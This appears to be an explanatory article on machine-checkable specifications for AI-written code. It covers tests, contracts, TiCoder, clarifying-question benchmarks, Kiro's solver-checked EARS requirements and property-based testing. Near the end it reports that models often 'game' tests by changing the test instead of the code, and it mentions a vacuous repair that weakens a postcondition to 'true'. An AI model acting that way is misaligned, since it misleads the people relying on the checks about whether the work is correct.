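# Machine-Checkable Specifications as an Interface Between People and AI in Software and Hardware Design

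## What a machine-checkable specification is and why a prompt is not one

A machine-checkable specification describes what a program or circuit must do, precisely enough for a tool to check whether a given one does it. It leaves the method open. People who ask an AI system for software rarely supply such a specification. They write a prompt in ordinary language, and the model writes code that fits one interpretation of it.

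Take the request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. On the list [1,2,3,2,4], one reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives [1,2,3,4]. Another throws out every number that occurs more than once and gives [1,3,4]. The example comes from Shuvendu Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026), an article from Microsoft Research. A typical model, Lahiri notes, replies with a one-line Python function that keeps one copy of each number. The function runs, looks right, and is wrong for anyone who wanted [1,3,4]. Two lines, adapted from Lahiri's, settle which was meant:

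```python
for n in result: assert numbers.count(n) == 1
for n in numbers: assert n in result or numbers.count(n) > 1
```

Everything in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and everything that occurs exactly once in the input must appear in the result. The answer [1,2,3,4] violates the first condition, because 2 occurs twice in the input.

Lahiri uses the term *intent gap* for the difference between what a person means and what the delivered program does. *Intent formalization* is the work of turning an informal request into checkable specifications, usually with a model's help. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a request as leaving this gap open when it has two plausible readings that require different outputs for at least one input. Their benchmark includes the duplicates request. To measure how often the same prompt produces different programs,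 they also had each model write five programs per request and counted how often two of the five behaved differently on some test. On one set of 164 tasks, ambiguous wording raised that rate from 14.1% to 28.3% for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

### Stating a requirement and checking it

The two `assert` lines are a *postcondition*, a condition that must hold of a function's result. A *precondition* must hold before the function runs, and the postcondition is guaranteed only if it does. A function's preconditions and postconditions together make up its *contract*. Leonardo de Moura, who created the programming language and proof tool Lean, describes an example in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. The theorem's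 precondition is that the data must be smaller than 1024³ bytes, about a gigabyte.

Checking a contract requires a *verifier*, a tool that checks a program or circuit against a specification by running it, searching its states or proving a theorem. Hillel Wayne's *What is a "Specification"?* (Computer Things newsletter, 2021) distinguishes a statement from its check and points out that the same statement can be checked in many ways, such as with hand-picked examples, sweeps over many inputs, types or a proof. Wayne also shows that an incorrect function can satisfy an example. If the only requirement on a maximum function is that it return 3 for [1,3,2], a function that returns the largest absolute value satisfies it but returns 5 instead of 1 for [-5,1].

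Lahiri sorts checks into three strengths. Tests run the program on a finite set of chosen inputs, so both versions of the duplicates function would pass a test whose list has no repeated numbers. Runtime checks are stronger because they also cover inputs nobody thought of. If the programmer leaves the two `assert` lines in the delivered function, they run on every call. They slow the program (here considerably, since `count` scans the whole list again for every element), and they catch a wrong result only after the program has produced it.

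A proof covers every input that meets the precondition, before anyone uses the program. Many verifiers get their proofs from an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. The verifier uses the solver to search for an input that meets the precondition but leads to a result that breaks the postcondition. If no such input can exist, the contract holds. If one does, the solver can often produce it. Sometimes the solver finds no answer either way. With a *proof assistant*, a person or a model builds the proof step by step, and the tool checks each step. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) lists Rocq, Isabelle, Lean, F\* and Agda among the established proof assistants and proof-oriented languages. De Moura argues for proof assistants because a core of a few thousand lines does all the checking, which is small enough for people to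 audit in full, whereas proofs that rely on solvers often break when the solver changes. De Moura created Lean and so has a stake in the matter, but the point about what one has to trust still holds.

### Four levels of specification

Lahiri arranges specifications on a spectrum from partial to complete.

| Level | The duplicates request at this level | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | `remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4])` returns `[1,3,4]` | Runs the program on that input |
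| Code contracts | The two `assert` lines | Evaluates them whenever the function runs |
| Logical contracts | `ensures forall x :: x in result <==> multiset(numbers)[x] == 1` | Tries to prove the statement for all inputs |
| Domain-specific languages | Not worth building for one small function | Generates the program from the specification |

The logical contract in the table uses the syntax of Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. It combines the two Python lines into one condition: for every x, x is in the result if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input. Dafny and Verus, a similar system for Rust, mark preconditions with "requires" and postconditions with "ensures". Tests and code contracts need no special language and work in Python or Java. A domain-specific language is a notation for one narrow family of tasks. Its specifications are complete enough for a tool to generate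 correct code from them. Requirements documents in plain prose, such as those GitHub's Spec Kit organises, fall outside the spectrum because no tool can mechanically check code against them.

The levels work together, as when a few tests expose a mistaken postcondition. They are ordered from least to most complete, but a more complete level doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of program. A domain-specific language can express everything about the few kinds of program it covers, whereas a test can give one fact about almost any program.

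### Why only the user can say that a specification is right

A specification is *sound* if it accepts every correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects every incorrect one. If someone adds to the duplicates contract that the result must be shorter than the input, the contract becomes unsound, because it rejects the correct answer for [1,2,3], which has no duplicates to remove. If someone instead deletes the second `assert` line, the contract becomes badly incomplete, because a function that always returns an empty list now passes.

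Even the original pair of lines is incomplete for most purposes. For the input [1,2,3,2,4], the results [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4] both satisfy the two lines, because neither line fixes the order of the result or forbids repeats. The zlib theorem is incomplete in a similar way. On its own, it would hold even if the two functions compressed nothing and returned their input unchanged. A proof cannot fill these gaps, because it shows only that the program satisfies the specification as written.

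A specification gives code an oracle, meaning an independent source of right answers, but the specification itself can be checked only against what somebody intended. As Lahiri writes, "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user." Researchers can automatically estimate a specification's soundness and completeness from examples of right and wrong outputs, but somebody who knows the intention has to confirm that the examples are right.

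Tools can still do part of the job. *Requirements analysis*, from the developers of Kiro, a coding tool that turns prompts into structured requirements, explains that software can detect when two requirements contradict each other or when no requirement covers a situation, since those are faults whatever the user had in mind. When a sentence has two sensible readings, the tool can find a case where they lead to different results and ask the user which is right.

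### What vague prompts cost

*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much flawed task descriptions degrade the code that models write, using two standard sets of small Python tasks, HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (974). GPT-4 wrote an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each description. Five researchers reviewed these versions, and the team repaired those that read unnaturally or lacked the intended fault. Seven models then wrote code, which the team scored on the original tests.

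On HumanEval, GPT-4 solved 73.8% of the tasks from the clear descriptions, 45.1% from the incomplete ones, 34.8% from the ambiguous ones and 6.7% from the contradictory ones. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B, solved 86.0%, 61.1%, 56.1% and 8.5%, in the same order. Nearly all of GPT-4's programs still ran without an error, but the share that ran and gave wrong answers rose from 24.4% with clear descriptions to 64.6% with ambiguous ones. The models also could not reliably sort clear descriptions from unclear ones when asked to. The best score was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

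The figure for contradictory requests deserves the least weight, since no program can satisfy a contradictory request and the tests check only for the original meaning. That scoring suits ambiguous requests, because a model that picks the other sensible reading has written a decent program for a different request, which is the intent gap. The models are old, and Larbi and colleagues concede that some of the drop in scores may come from rewording tasks the models had memorised.

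*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that longer prompts only partly solve the problem of missing requirements, although it studied prompts that drive AI applications rather than requests for code. The study collected 60 plausible requirements for applications that explain code, advise travellers and describe products. Each prompt stated some requirements and left out others, and automatic checkers, which people had validated, recorded which ones the output met. Leaving a requirement unstated lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average, though in 41.1% of cases the models still met it almost every time. After a model was updated, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, nearly double the share for stated ones. However, stating many requirements together also lowered accuracy. The models followed a single requirement 98.7% of the time, but GPT-4o's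 average fell to 85.0% when a prompt stated 19 of them.

A model could also ask about details missing from a prompt. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and let models ask questions before writing code. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the problems with full descriptions and 41.1% with incomplete ones. On average, the incomplete descriptions lacked about 1.6 details, and GPT-5 asked 0.7 questions per problem.

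Newer models ask more questions but still fall short. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 tasks built from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, with a second model playing the client. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap recent OpenAI model, completed 6% of the tasks without contact with the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, reached 67% after asking. The jump from 6% overstates the benefit of asking a little, because the missing details included how the tests call the program, which nobody could guess. Some of the early failures therefore had nothing to do with misunderstanding a client. Even with every requirement, Luna failed a quarter of the tasks, and the acceptance tests were needed to show which ones. Clear prose removes much of the guesswork,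 but somebody still has to check whether the code meets the requirements.

### From reviewing code to reviewing specifications

Traditionally, programmers checked code by having another programmer read it. Coding agents, which let a model edit files and run commands in a loop until a task is done, make this harder. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. A review cited in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) found that AI-assisted work lengthened code review times by up to 91%.

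*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of such code has become a formality because people approve code that looks right and passes the tests. It proposes that agents do the reviewing instead. They may well catch more bugs, but a reviewing agent needs something to compare the code with. If it has only the original prompt, it has to choose between [1,2,3,4] and [1,3,4], just as the agent that wrote the function did.

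The alternative is for people to focus on the specification, the statement of what the code should do. *Specification-first convergence* describes one version, in which people and tools audit a written specification before the agent generates anything, then audit the code against it. De Moura expects specification to become the core of engineering once AI writes the implementations. He suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, which programmers may find easier than logic. The AI must then prove that its fast program is equivalent to the slow one.

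Ferris and Bonilla studied a woman without formal training in software who ran a healthcare platform that agents had written. She could not read the code, so she approved plans, tried features on a private copy of the system and decided what went live. This worked for what she could see. She relied on automatic checks for properties she could not see, but several of the backup monitors confirmed only that intermediate steps had happened, not that a usable backup existed. This is a single case, but the monitors had the same kind of fault as the duplicates contract, in that they worked as written but checked too weak a condition.

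### Three measures for comparing interfaces

Ways of stating requirements to a machine can be compared on three measures. *Expressiveness* is the range of requirements a notation can state. *Human effort* is the time and skill a person needs to write, read and approve a specification. *Checkability* is how much of the work of checking a program against its specification a tool can automate, and how strong the resulting evidence is, from a few sampled runs to a proof for every input.

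Even in the smallest example, a specification that covers more cases can be harder for a person to check. Anyone who wants [1,3,4] can approve a test in a few seconds, but the test fixes the answer for only one list. The Dafny contract covers every list, and a verifier can try to prove that the code satisfies it. But a reader who overlooks the difference between `<==>` (if and only if) and `==>` (implies) could approve a contract that an empty list always satisfies.

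## Tests offered to the user for approval: TiCoder

A single test is easy to approve, but people struggle to think up enough informative tests in advance. TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft, has a language model write the tests, so the user only has to say whether each one is right. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) introduced TiCoder and tried it with OpenAI's Codex model. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) studied how programmers work with it.

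### From a request to a question

The user describes a function in ordinary language. The model writes a batch of candidate programs and, separately, a batch of tests, each pairing an input with an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the user a test on which the programs disagree. The user answers yes, no or undefined. Undefined means the function was never meant to handle that input, such as a negative number given to a square root function. TiCoder drops the programs that fail the test if the answer is yes, those that pass if it is no, and none if it is undefined. After a few rounds, the user receives the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

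Lahiri gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists. One test expects [2,3] for the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], and the user says yes. Another expects [2,2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], and the user says no, because each shared element should appear only once. Here are three programs that a model might plausibly write for this request, with their results on the two inputs:

| Candidate | `[1,2,3]` and `[2,3,4]` | `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` |
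|---|---|---|
| `sorted(set(a) & set(b))` | `[2,3]` | `[2]` |
| `[x for x in a if x in b]` | `[2,3]` | `[2,2]` |
| `[x for x in a for y in b if x == y]` | `[2,3]` | `[2,2,2,2]` |

All three programs pass the test the user approved, so that approval removes none of them. Rejecting the output [2,2] removes the program that returns it, but not the one that returns [2,2,2,2], because a rejection doesn't specify the correct output. In a variant of TiCoder, the user types the correct output instead, and typing [2] would leave only the program that uses sets.

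### Choosing the question

A good question removes many programs whichever way the user answers. Suppose the model has written eight candidate programs, exactly one is right, and each is equally likely to be right. A test that four pass and four fail leaves four programs after either answer. If seven pass and one fails, seven remain with probability 7/8 and one remains with probability 1/8, so the average is (7 × 7 + 1 × 1)/8 = 6.25. In general, a test that *k* of *n* programs pass leaves (*k*² + (*n* − *k*)²)/*n* on average, which is smallest when *k* is half of *n*. Three even splits reduce eight programs to one, while tests that each single out one program could take seven questions.

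TiCoder scores each test by comparing the number of programs that pass it with the number that fail, dividing the smaller number by the larger. An even split scores 1, a 7/1 split scores 1/7, and a test on which all the programs agree scores 0. The score ignores programs that crash, so TiCoder can ask the user about a test that rules out no programs. In an example from Fakhoury and colleagues, the top-ranked test concerned an empty list. Of 80 distinct programs, 8 passed it, 11 failed it and 61 crashed, for a score of 8/11. The intended function also crashes on an empty list, so the answer was undefined and TiCoder kept all 80 programs.

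A more serious problem with choosing tests by disagreement is that it can miss a mistake every candidate makes. If every candidate for the duplicates request keeps one copy of each number, they all fail the test that expects [1,3,4]. That test then scores 0, even though it is the one the user most needs to see.

### The user study

Fakhoury and colleagues recruited 15 people for the main experiment. Lahiri's article describes them as professional developers, but the study's table lists six from industry and nine from academia. Each person did three tasks, each with a different assistant, in an order that balanced tasks and assistants. Every task had five versions of one small Python function, one correct and four with bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced. Participants had up to 15 minutes to say whether any version was correct and, if so, which one. They could run the code but not edit it.

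One assistant listed the five programs. The other two first asked participants about two tests, requesting either a yes-or-no answer or the expected output, and then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. Participants who answered correctly had three or four programs left to judge.

| | Plain list | Yes or no | User types the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
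| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% was not. Both kinds of question significantly lowered the mental load that participants reported, while the differences in time could be due to chance. A shorter list raises the chance of a lucky guess only from one in five to one in three or four, so guessing can't explain most of the gain. The tests also gave people something concrete to reason with. A participant with the plain list struggled to ask what "increasing contiguous subsequence" meant until they made up an example, while people who had a test could point to it.

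Users made more mistakes when they had to type the output themselves. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer typed 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a test with the wrong answer, 3. A wrong yes or no removes every correct program, so they recommend letting users skip a test they are unsure of.

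The study is small, and its conditions favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose tests that would catch one or two of the buggy programs, and every list of programs included a correct one. The participants also judged programs against a written task, which is easier than working out what they wanted themselves. The result is good evidence that a well-chosen example helps people judge a short function, but it provides little evidence about how well they would judge a change spread across many files.

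### Benchmark results with simulated users

Separate experiments simulated the user with a hidden reference solution, which determined the answer to every question about a test. Lahiri and colleagues reported that, with Codex on MBPP, the top program was correct for 48.4% of tasks before any questions, 70.5% after one and 85.5% after up to five. Fakhoury and colleagues then tested seven models on MBPP and HumanEval. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on HumanEval rose from 62.6% to 78.4% after one yes-or-no question and to 81.3% after five. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of about 46 percentage points within five questions. But the average of its results for all seven models on both benchmarks is about 33.5 points, even when the simulated user supplies the tests' outputs, and the strongest models gained about 20 points.

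These figures are upper bounds for real users because the answers came from a reference solution, whereas a real user may misread a test or not know the answer. The 2026 survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* notes that a reference solution settles questions that a user may find ambiguous. TiCoder can also only choose among its candidate programs. GPT-4-turbo produced at least one correct program in 100 attempts on 89.6% of the HumanEval tasks, and asking the user more questions could not yield a correct program for the rest.

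Using tests to filter programs worked better than putting them in the prompt. GPT-4-32k solved 65.3% of HumanEval with one of the benchmark's own tests in the prompt and 70.4% with all of them, compared with 76.1% after one TiCoder question. A model can still generate a program that fails a test in its prompt, whereas a filter removes any program that fails the test.

### From examples to general assertions

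Models can write postconditions as well as tests. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) report that GPT-4 wrote one postcondition for each reading of the duplicates request. The postcondition for the intended reading amounted to only the first of the two `assert` lines, so an empty list would satisfy it.

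Endres and colleagues measured this weakness on the HumanEval tasks, using a much larger set of tests. They counted a postcondition as correct if the reference solution satisfied it on every test, and checked how many buggy programs it rejected. When the prompt asked for the function's full behaviour, 63% of GPT-4's postconditions were correct, and the correct ones rejected 85% of the buggy programs on average. When it asked for just one aspect of the behaviour, 77% were correct, but the correct ones rejected only 52%. In a hand-labelled sample, the most common kind of condition checked only the type of the result, such as whether it was an integer. Conditions of that kind rejected 27% of the buggy programs on average.

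The team then used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, each with a faulty and a repaired version of the code. They included the 525 bugs they could reproduce with Java 8. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it held in every test of the repaired code and failed in at least one test of the faulty code. One bug was in a function that wrapped text to a given width but sometimes produced longer lines. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition from the comments alone, requiring that no line exceed the width, and it caught the bug.

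Across two models and two prompts, the postconditions caught 64 of the 525 bugs, or about one in eight. The best single combination of model and prompt caught 47, or 9%. The total also depends on the repaired code, which the researchers used to discard incorrect postconditions. In the best combination, 73% of GPT-4's postconditions compiled but only 39% also held in the repaired code, so about a third would have raised false alarms. A developer with only the faulty code would have had to separate these from the real bugs.

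The researchers also ran Daikon, an older tool that infers conditions from a program's runs, on 101 bugs that either the postconditions or a test-writing tool called TOGA had caught. Daikon's conditions exposed only three of the bugs, and two of those conditions were wrong. Conditions inferred from a faulty program tend to describe what it does, including its faults, while a comment can preserve what its author meant.

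Approved tests can in turn expose weak postconditions. *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that repairs code and its specification until the two agree. For a function that finds the first odd number in a list, one "repair" would replace the postconditions with `true`. Any program satisfies `true`, so the specification would be *vacuous*, meaning that it can be proved but rules out almost nothing. A trusted test requiring a valid position for [2,3,4] blocks this repair, because `true` doesn't imply a valid position. Such tests help people who would rather judge an example than a formula, and people make many errors when reading logic.

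### Clarifying questions with current models

The models in these studies are now old, and in more recent work models ask many of their questions in English. When models decide for themselves whether to ask, they ask about some missing details far more often than others. Fang and colleagues found that on ClarifyCodeBench, the benchmark with deleted details, three of five models asked about a missing unit of measurement two-thirds of the time. None asked about a missing comparison rule, such as how to break ties, more than an eighth of the time. When a problem lacked two details, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time.

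Comparing programs finds more of the gaps, but it also produces needless questions, because programs can differ through coding errors. The same group's new method, *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), starts from the questions instead. A model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already settles. It then writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. CONTRA keeps a question only if, on some input, most of the programs for one answer agree on a result and most of those for the other agree on a different one. Because it writes programs to fit each answer, CONTRA can uncover a choice that ordinarily sampled programs would all have handled the same way.

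The table compares CONTRA with letting the model ask questions and with ClarifyGPT, a 2024 system that asks questions when sampled programs give different outputs. The middle columns show averages across GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Questions that hit a missing detail | Missing details found | Correct final programs, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides whether to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% | 62.5% |
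| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 64.0% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 64.6% |

CONTRA asks much better questions, but GPT-5.5's programs improved by only about two points. CONTRA still misses most of the deleted details, and a strong model probably guesses many of them correctly without asking. Asking helped far more on the Upwork jobs in SWE-Clar, where clients had left out much more. Even there, Li and colleagues found requirements for which a model's code did not match its own answers about what the client wanted.

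### Larger changes

In its benchmarks, TiCoder sampled 100 programs and 50 tests per task. That is practical for a ten-line function, but Lahiri notes that sampling takes a lot of computation for large blocks of code or tasks that span several functions. With a coding agent, each candidate could require a complete run over a codebase. Kiro avoids sampling programs by deriving two-option questions from a logical form of the requirements.

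CONTRA takes another approach, using a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the agent finishes, a separate model reviews the request and the changes, and lists the decisions that the request left open. For an unresolved choice, it writes one alternative version and a test that the current code should pass and the alternative should fail. Until someone confirms the choice, the test only records what the code does. In a demonstration, the request was to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to the Python library Requests. The agent's code advertised every format that an underlying library supported, and the plugin's test showed how this differed from adding Brotli alone. The run cost $0.70, including $0.47 for the coding. On 40 small tasks from six Python projects, the plugin reported 262 decisions, 116 of which were missing from the agent's own account of its work.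 The plugin has not yet been tested in a study with developers.

Aporia, an extension for the VS Code editor, asks the user questions before the agent writes anything. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a conference website that needs access rules. Aporia asks whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. The user says yes and adds that reviewers shouldn't see authors' names either. Aporia stores the decision in an editable list and writes tests for it, which the agent later runs against its code. In a study of 14 programmers, participants understood what their code did more accurately with Aporia than with a conventional planning agent.

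In Aporia the user approves a sentence, and a model turns it into tests. Early users found the full tests overwhelming, so Aporia collapses them under one-line summaries. That makes a large change manageable, but a user who reads only the summaries can miss a test that checks the wrong thing. TiCoder avoids that risk by showing the user the test itself, but the user has to answer more questions. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), another survey, suggests comparing targeted questions with approval of every test, to see how many errors each interruption prevents.

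## Requirements in structured English checked by a solver: Kiro

Approving tests one at a time becomes tedious for a whole application. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services, lets people approve requirements instead. The user describes a feature, and a model drafts requirements, a design and a list of tasks, pausing for approval between phases. A coding agent then carries out the tasks. The requirements are English sentences in a restricted form that people can read without training and a model can translate into formulas. An SMT solver checks these formulas before any code exists.

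### EARS and Spec Kit

Kiro's requirements follow EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which Mavin, Wilkinson, Harwood and Novak published in 2009. Each sentence states what the system SHALL do, and a keyword at the start shows when the rule applies. These examples are for a website where owners manage rental properties:

| Pattern | When the rule applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| WHEN | After a normal event | WHEN the owner confirms a deletion, THE Platform SHALL hide the property |
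| WHILE | As long as a state lasts | WHILE a property has a tenant, THE Platform SHALL list it as occupied |
| IF … THEN | After an error or unwanted event | IF a tenant still holds a lease, THEN THE Platform SHALL refuse the deletion |
| WHERE | In versions with an optional feature | WHERE the audit module is present, THE Platform SHALL log each deletion |
| No keyword | Always | THE Platform SHALL require a login |

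Kiro is part of a wider movement called *spec-driven development*, in which people and agents write a specification before the agent writes code. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) describes the definition as still in flux. GitHub's Spec Kit, another popular tool, takes an agent through four phases (specify, plan, tasks and implement), and the user starts each one. Its documents are plain prose that no tool can check mechanically, but the user can ask an agent to compare the finished code with them. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal et al., 2026) points out that an agent may accept code simply because an ambiguous requirement allows several implementations.

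### From vague sentences to formulas

Kiro's *requirements analysis* is an optional step before the design phase. A model first rewrites vague criteria, because a sentence such as "the system shall implement soft deletion" would otherwise become a single true-or-false variable, which gives a solver nothing to reason about.

Kiro's example of the rewriting starts with five criteria for deleting a rental property. One required the platform to remove the record, while another required it to keep the record for audits and hide it from users. The audit criterion also prescribed a database technique, and another criterion used WHEN for an error. The model corrected these faults and added three criteria, for properties with active leases, properties that don't exist and owners who cancel the deletion. The additions are sensible, but they are product decisions. An owner might want to delete a property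 whose lease is about to end. The model has ruled this out, and noticing that requires reading the new list of eight criteria.

Next, a model translates each criterion into SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. It declares variables for the events, states and outputs, and turns each conditional criterion into an implication. The keyword clause goes on the left and the SHALL clause on the right. The model also adds background facts that nobody wrote down, such as that a duration can't be negative. Here are two plausible translations of a requirement to remove the record once the owner confirms:

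```lisp
(=> confirmed (not record_exists))                  ; gone for good
(=> confirmed (and record_exists (not visible)))    ; kept but hidden
```

Kiro has the model translate the same sentence several times and uses the solver to group translations that mean the same thing. Two translations are equivalent if no situation satisfies one but not the other. The two above are not equivalent, because when the owner has confirmed and the record exists but users can't see it, the "kept but hidden" formula holds and the "gone for good" formula fails. Translations with only cosmetic differences, such as the order of two conditions, stay in the same group.

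To measure how much the translations disagree, Kiro computes their *semantic entropy*. In bits, the formula is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of the translations in each group. If all ten translations land in one group, *p* is 1 and *H* = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. If they split six to four, *H* = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.442 + 0.529, or about 0.97 bits. Ten translations with ten different meanings give 3.32 bits.

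Kiro compares the result with two thresholds. If the result is below the lower one, Kiro accepts the largest group's reading. If it is above the upper one, Kiro discards the translations, and somebody has to reword the requirement. If it is between the two, Kiro asks the user about a situation in which the two largest groups differ. In the deletion example, it asks whether the record should disappear entirely or stay in storage, hidden from users. Kiro's article doesn't give values for the thresholds, although they matter. A nine-to-one split scores 0.47 bits, so with a lower threshold of 0.5, Kiro would drop the minority reading without asking the user.

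Low entropy shows only that the model's interpretations of a sentence are consistent. If it misreads the sentence the same way all ten times, *H* is 0 and the user gets no question. TiCoder has the same limitation.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, tested the idea independently of Amazon. Their system, VERIMED, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. For twelve requirements, the five translations were not all equivalent. Some of the ambiguity was clearly in the requirements themselves. For example, one set an air-detection limit for flow rates of 0 to 200 mL/min and another set one for 200 to 400, so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. A model then reworded the twelve requirements using the solver's examples, after which all the translations agreed. The agreement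 shows that the new wording is clear, but a person still has to check that the model chose the safe reading. The reported averages also imply that a flagged requirement had about four different meanings among its five translations, too many for a question with two options to settle.

### Contradictions and gaps

The solver can then use the formulas to look for faults that involve several requirements at once. Kiro's example is an order system with five rules, which are shortened here. A backorder is an order that waits for new stock. In the formulas, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies".

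| | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | WHEN a customer submits an order AND stock is available, fulfil it | submitted ∧ stock → fulfilled |
| R2 | WHEN a customer submits an order AND stock is unavailable, put it on backorder | submitted ∧ ¬stock → backordered |
| R3 | Never put an order on backorder | ¬backordered |
| R4 | WHEN a customer cancels an order, refund the payments | cancelled → refunded |
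| R5 | WHILE an order is in the cancelled-and-refunded state, do not fulfil it | closed → ¬fulfilled |

All five formulas hold when nobody submits or cancels anything, so checking only whether they can hold together reveals no problem. But customers decide when to order, so the rules have to allow some response to every input. Kiro therefore also checks what happens when a rule's trigger is true. If a customer submits an order and there is no stock, R2 requires a backorder and R3 forbids it. The solver finds no way to satisfy both and returns R2 and R3 as the smallest set of conflicting rules.

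A less obvious conflict arises when a customer resubmits an order that is already cancelled and refunded. If there is stock, R1 requires the system to fulfil the order and R5 forbids it. If there is no stock, R2 and R3 conflict as before. Fixing only R3 would therefore leave the contradiction between R1 and R5.

The solver also looks for situations that no rule covers. If nobody has just submitted or cancelled an order, and it isn't in the cancelled-and-refunded state, then R1, R2, R4 and R5 don't apply. R3 always applies, but it only forbids something. An order waiting for payment, for example, would have no rule for what should happen to it.

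Kiro turns each finding into a question with two answers. Answer A keeps a requirement as it is, and answer B makes a specific change. For the order system, the questions could look like this:

| Finding | Question | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 and R3 conflict | Does the ban on backorders apply when stock runs out? | Yes, keep R3 and change R2 to match | No, add an exception to R3 |
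| R1 and R5 conflict | Should a refunded order stay closed if the customer resubmits it? | Yes, keep R5 and change R1 to match | No, let a new submission reopen the order |
| No rule applies | Is it intentional that waiting orders have no rule? | Yes, leave the rules alone | No, send a reminder after seven days |

After the user answers, a model rewrites the requirements. Kiro can also generate scenarios that the rules allow or forbid, such as using cached data when fresh data is available, and ask whether the user intended that. There are usually too many to show, so a model selects the ones it rates as surprising. The user therefore won't see a scenario that would surprise them if the model doesn't rate it that way. Users can also let a model answer the questions, which saves time but leaves out the only person who knows what was intended.

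Many findings also depend on unstated facts about the business. If the shop gives every resubmitted order a new number, a closed order can never come back, and the conflict between R1 and R5 is a false alarm. Kiro tries to reduce false alarms by having a model suggest background facts several times and keeping those that recur. Its developers say that better models of such unstated knowledge offer the most room for improvement. A wrong background fact, such as a false assumption that closed orders never return, can also hide a real conflict.

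Consistent requirements can still be wrong. Hall and Eiers planted a fault in each of the 64 dialysis requirements, one at a time, and every faulty set still passed VERIMED's consistency check. One fault reversed the rule that the machine must disconnect and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C. VERIMED detected 63 of the 64 faults, but only by comparing each faulty requirement with the correct original, which someone writing a new requirement doesn't have. Its consistency check was the weak kind that R1 to R5 pass, so Kiro's check might have caught a few of the faults. Neither check can catch a wrong temperature limit that contradicts no other requirement.

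### Properties derived from requirements

Requirements analysis ends before there is any code. To check the code, Kiro uses *property-based testing*, in which a person or a model states a rule for all inputs and a tool tries to break it with random ones. Pierce (2026), in *Properties for the People*, gives a small example in Python:

```python
def test_reverse_reverse(lst):
    assert reverse(reverse(lst)) == lst
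```

Reversing a list twice should give back the original. The tool generates lists until one violates this property, then *shrinks* that list by removing parts while the test still fails. The programmer sees a short counterexample such as [1,2] instead of a list of a thousand items. Like the zlib theorem, the property is incomplete, because a `reverse` function that returns its input unchanged always passes.

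EARS sentences fit this form well because the keyword clause restricts the inputs and the SHALL clause becomes the assertion. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* gives the example of a car-sales website, where a car should appear in a user's favourites after the user adds it. An ordinary test checks this for one user and one car, but the property covers any user and any car, and the tool tries unusual names and cars of every status. During the design phase, Kiro picks the requirements it can test this way and links each property to its requirement. Running the tests is optional by default. When one fails, the user and the agent decide whether the code, the test or the requirement is wrong. Swaminathan and Ilinca observe in *Kiro is generally available* that models often "game" tests by changing the test instead of the code, so the user has good reason to review that decision.

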